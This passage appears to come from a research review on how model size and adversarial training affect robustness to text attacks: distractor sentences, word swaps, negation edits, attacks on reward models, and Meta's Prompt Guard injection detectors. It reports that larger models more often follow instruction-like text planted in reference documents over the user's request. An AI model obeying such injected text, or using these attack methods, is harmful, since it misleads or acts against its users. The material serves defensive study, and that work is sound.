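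With the gradient-based attack, every Pythia model kept or improved its clean accuracy. Even the model with 7.6 million parameters, about half the size of ELECTRA-small, did so when four fifths of its training examples in most rounds were adversarial. ELECTRA-small lost clean accuracy with only 10% adversarial examples. A small transformer can evidently train on mostly adversarial examples without a robustness-accuracy trade-off, at least when the task is easy. However, the Pythia models had already learned the task from 20,000 clean examples and could keep drawing from them throughout, advantages that ELECTRA-small probably lacked.

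On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more compute in total, because each round uses more in a larger model.

An example from the first version shows how these two effects can balance out. Eight rounds made a model with 17.6 million parameters more robust than four rounds made one with 44.7 million. In that version, round r used 2,000 clean examples and 200 × (r − 1) attacked ones, so the smaller model processed 21,600 examples in all and the larger one 9,200. Leaving aside the search for attacks, the cost is roughly proportional to parameters times examples:

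17.6 million × 21,600 = 3.8 × 10¹¹

44.7 million × 9,200 = 4.1 × 10¹¹

The smaller model ended up more robust at slightly lower cost, but it needed twice as many rounds of new attacks.

Like the scaling law for images, this suggests that a shortage of adversarial examples could have held ELECTRA-small back, since Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh had only 1,779 from AddSent.

One of the 2025 findings fits the ELECTRA results less well. Larger models kept any initial lead in robustness, but adversarial training did not extend it. Howe and colleagues plot success rates on a log-odds scale, on which equal steps multiply the odds by equal factors. On AddSent, adversarial training raised ELECTRA-small's odds of a correct answer from 1.2 to 2.0, a factor of 1.7, and ELECTRA-base's from 2.2 to 7.6, a factor of 3.5. ELECTRA-base therefore extended its lead more than the Pythia results would suggest. An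 unsuitable learning rate for ELECTRA-small, or test questions in the training data, could produce such a difference.

### Attacks in a new position or of a new kind

In a test similar to Jia and Liang's AddSentMod, Howe and colleagues trained models to resist strings at the end of the text, then inserted the strings elsewhere. Larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the string came nine tenths of the way through a spam prompt, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string at the very beginning, although the test was so demanding that they did only one run per model.

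Robustness also depended on task difficulty. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters was robust to the moved string on the spam task but not on the harder harmlessness task.

Because the Pythia models share their pretraining data, this is good evidence that a larger model can learn something more general from the same attack. But the benefit covered only a small change in position. More varied examples may provide it with less compute, since Wang and Bansal largely solved the same problem in a model older than BERT by inserting distractors at random positions.

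After training against the gradient-based attack, models of all sizes also became more robust to a weaker attack with a different search method, roughly in proportion to their gains against the first. Size therefore gave no such advantage when the kind of attack changed.

The two versions differ on the opposite case, in which models train on random strings and then face the gradient-based attack. In the 2024 version, attack success fell below 25% within four rounds for Pythia models with more than 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% after ten rounds for the best of the smaller models. Howe and colleagues suggested that the ability to generalize in this way might emerge once a model is large enough. A threshold at 100 million parameters would have fit the capacity explanation well, since it falls between ELECTRA-small and ELECTRA-base.

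In the 2025 version, however, the smaller models gained more than the larger ones, with attack success against them falling from above 95% to below 75%. The researchers now suspect that small models recognize attacks by simple cues, which random strings are enough to teach. The later experiments started from models trained on ten times as many clean examples, so the threshold may have resulted from the earlier setup.

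### When attackers also get more compute

A fixed test set like AddSent cannot show what happens if the attacker tries harder. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of a successful attack rise steadily with the compute spent on it. If ρ is the success rate and κ the attacker's compute, then approximately

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log κ + b

Adversarial training lowers the attack success rate. On the spam task, adversarial training with just 0.001% of the compute used in pretraining reduced an attack's success rate against Pythia models from 50% to less than 10%.

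They also calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. At every size, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the defender's, for instance, doubling the defender's would raise the attacker's by only 41%. Attackers therefore benefit when both sides double their compute on a model of a given size. This advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend. That suggestion extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

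For distractor sentences the contest is much smaller, because even AddSent chooses among only a few prepared sentences.

### A scaling law for retrieval encoders

Some of the clearest evidence at ELECTRA's scale comes from dense retrieval, in which an encoder turns a search query and each passage into vectors, and passages are ranked by how well their vectors match the query's. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes BERT encoders with 0.5 to 82 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, on a collection of web searches. All the encoders come from Google's BERT releases, so the effect of size is easier to isolate than in a comparison across model families. The attack replaces important words in a low-ranked passage with synonyms to raise its rank.

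Before adversarial training, robustness generally improved with size but fluctuated too much to fit a scaling law. After adversarial training, the loss under attack followed

L = (M / N)^μ + δ

where N is the number of parameters, M = 6.94 × 10⁵, μ = 1.14 and δ = 0.22. The term δ is the loss that remains however large the encoder gets. The fit has an R² of 0.908, compared with 0.999 for ordinary searches.

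For BERT encoders with as many parameters in their layers as ELECTRA-small and ELECTRA-base (9.4 and 84.9 million), the formula gives

(0.694 / 9.4)^1.14 + 0.22 = 0.27

(0.694 / 84.9)^1.14 + 0.22 = 0.22

For ordinary searches with the same adversarially trained encoders, M is 8.34 × 10⁵, μ is 0.87 and δ is 0.38, so the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The larger size therefore lowers the ordinary loss about twice as much as it lowers the loss under attack. ELECTRA-base's lead after adversarial training was also greater on clean passages than on AddSent.

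Liu and colleagues fitted a similar formula for the amount of training data. They conclude that robustness depends more on data, and ordinary accuracy more on size. The exact values deserve some caution because the two formulas disagree about almost the same model. For the largest encoder with nearly all the training data, the size formula gives a loss under attack of 0.22 and the data formula gives 0.09.

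Adversarial training also produced a trade-off in this study. It gave the best robustness of the methods they compared but did poorly on ordinary searches. Their remedy was to keep both models and data the same and change how much each kind of example counts:

L_total = ω L_adversarial + (1 − ω) L_ordinary

The program adjusts the weight ω at every training step according to the ratio of the two losses. They estimated that balancing the losses well helped as much as making the model or the dataset several times larger. For ELECTRA-small, the equivalent would be to tune the weight of the adversarial examples before switching to a larger encoder.

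### Reward models that became easier to mislead

The trend can reverse when the attack adds a sentence instead of swapping synonyms. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests three reward models. The researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted the attack as successful if the score went up. They also edited bad answers until those answers outscored good ones.

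| Parameters | Added sentence | Typing errors and shuffled words | Gradient-guided word swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.46% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 billion | 0.56% | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 8 billion | 2.01% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

Added sentences misled the largest model about four times as often as the smallest, though still rarely. The middle model resisted all the other attacks best. As far as the researchers know, none of the three had adversarial training. All three were trained on the same 26 million comparisons of answers. However, the largest started from Llama 3.1 and the other two from Llama 3.2, so the test does not fully separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

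The researchers also trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model from the same Llama 3.2 model, using far fewer comparisons. Added sentences raised its scores 2.33% of the time. The two 3-billion-parameter models, trained on different data, therefore differed in robustness about as much as models did across the range from 1 to 8 billion parameters, although the two tests may have used different prompts.

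They then trained models on passages and answers with added sentences, penalizing any rise in score. The attack success rate fell from 2.33% to 0.03% for their reward model, from 21.1% to 0.2% for a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker, which reads the query and passage together, and from 31.2% to 10.2% for a 110-million-parameter retriever. None of the three lost accuracy on ordinary tests. The retriever stayed the most vulnerable, but it is the only one that encodes the query and passage separately, so its size may not be the reason.

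Gradient-based adversarial training helped much less against added sentences, lowering the attack success rate only to 28.2% for the retriever and 20.1% for the reranker.

### Negation at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters

Larger models may get better at ignoring superficial changes without getting better at noticing important ones. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested this by having a language model make small edits to existing test questions and checking the edits by hand. In one test, they gave three sizes of Llama 3.1 about 100 edited grade-school mathematics problems for each type of edit, and measured how often an edit turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The table shows some of these rates, in percent.

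| Edit | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Active to passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Synonyms and related words | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 edits | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Increasing the model's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters made it much more robust to most edits, but a further increase to 405 billion brought no clear benefit. Each edit was tested on 100 problems, so differences of a few points, including the small improvement on negation, may be due to chance.

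Most of the edits leave the solution unchanged, so the models only have to ignore them. But many of the negations change the solution, and the models often failed to account for the new condition. Otmakhova and colleagues see this as a sign of memorization. It also resembles the overstability that Jia and Liang described.

They tested the Llama models as released, without adding adversarial training. The three models come from one family, which limits other differences between them, but their training may not have been identical. Training may well matter more than size for negation. In the mathematics problems, 7% of negations affected GPT-5 and 9% affected DeepSeek R1, both reasoning models from 2025, compared with 15% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. On an instruction-following test, however, the reasoning models did no better than the others, and negation affected all five models in 22%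 to 24% of cases.

### Misleading passages in current language models

Language models now often answer questions from passages that a search system has found, some of which are irrelevant or wrong, a situation close to the one AddSent imitates. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on questions with and without distractors. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, but the main improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models with 14 and 32 billion gave nearly identical results. The comparison uses the models as released, so it does not show how much size would help after training on distractors.

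Any added text may be a problem for small models. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that when models of up to 3 billion parameters could answer a question from memory, good passages destroyed correct answers about as often as noisy ones. In a pilot test with 200 questions, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters answered 19.5% correctly without passages and 12.0% with them. Telling it that it could ignore the passages barely helped. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters also did worse with passages. A small model's lower score on a distractor test may therefore partly reflect general trouble using passages.

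The type of distractor can reverse the trend. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), the reference text contains phrases that look like instructions, and larger models across several families were more likely to follow them instead of the user's request. Apparently, the better a model is at following instructions, the more readily it mistakes incidental text for instructions. Targeted training made the models more robust without weakening their general ability to follow instructions. A distractor about Tadakatsu contains no instructions, so this weakness should matter less for AddSent.

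Results for other kinds of misleading input are also mixed. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) adds typing errors to mathematics problems and finds that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters perform much like the versions with 14 billion and 12 billion, respectively. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) puts false premises into questions about health, finance and law. Accuracy did not rise evenly with size across its six models, which also differ in training.

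Recent work still finds that distractors cause errors. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) takes questions that a language model can answer from the retrieved documents, alters one document, and finds clear drops in accuracy when that document contradicts the answer or is adversarial. It does not compare model sizes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different tokens, guarantees some susceptibility to irrelevant text. A softmax always gives a distractor some weight, but a small weight need not change the answer, so this argument does not establish a minimum error rate.

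It is less clear how the newest models perform on AddSent and AdversarialQA themselves. Any scores would need to be interpreted with caution, because both test sets have been public for years and could have entered the pretraining data. A chat model would also lose EM points for giving the right answer in its own words.

### Two sizes of a deployed detector

Some small encoders have a security job in larger systems. Meta's Prompt Guard models look for text that tries to override a language model's instructions, whether it comes from the user or from a document. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* gives results for two current detectors and for the previous version:

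| Detector | Attacks caught (English) | AUC, English | AUC, several languages | Time per text | Attacks prevented in an agent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 86 million | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 | 92.4 ms | 67.6% |
| Version 2, 86 million | 97.5% | 0.998 | 0.995 | 92.4 ms | 81.2% |
| Version 2, 22 million | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 | 19.3 ms | 78.4% |

The share of attacks caught is measured with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text. The times are for 512 tokens on an A100 GPU. The agent test allows a 3% loss of usefulness.

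The smaller detector is nearly five times as fast, but it misses 11.3% of attacks in English, while the larger one misses 2.5%. That gap of 8.8 points is large if each miss does serious harm. In the agent test, the gap is only 2.8 points.

Both current detectors were adversarially trained, in the sense that their training data included known attacks, some of which testers had used against earlier versions. The English benchmark draws on different datasets from the training data. But comparing the two detectors does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger one starts from a multilingual encoder and the smaller one from an encoder without multilingual pretraining. This difference explains much of the gap in other languages. The parameter counts also exclude token embeddings. Including them, the larger model has about 0.3 billion parameters.

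The share of attacks caught by the larger detector rose by 76.3 percentage points from version 1 to version 2, although both versions have the same base encoder. Meta attributes this mainly to a new loss function, which penalizes overconfident scores on harmless texts. Version 2 also has more training data and a tokenizer that is harder to fool. In its developer documentation, *Prompt Guard*, Meta expects developers with limited computing resources and only English text to prefer the 22-million-parameter model, despite its slightly lower rate of attack prevention.
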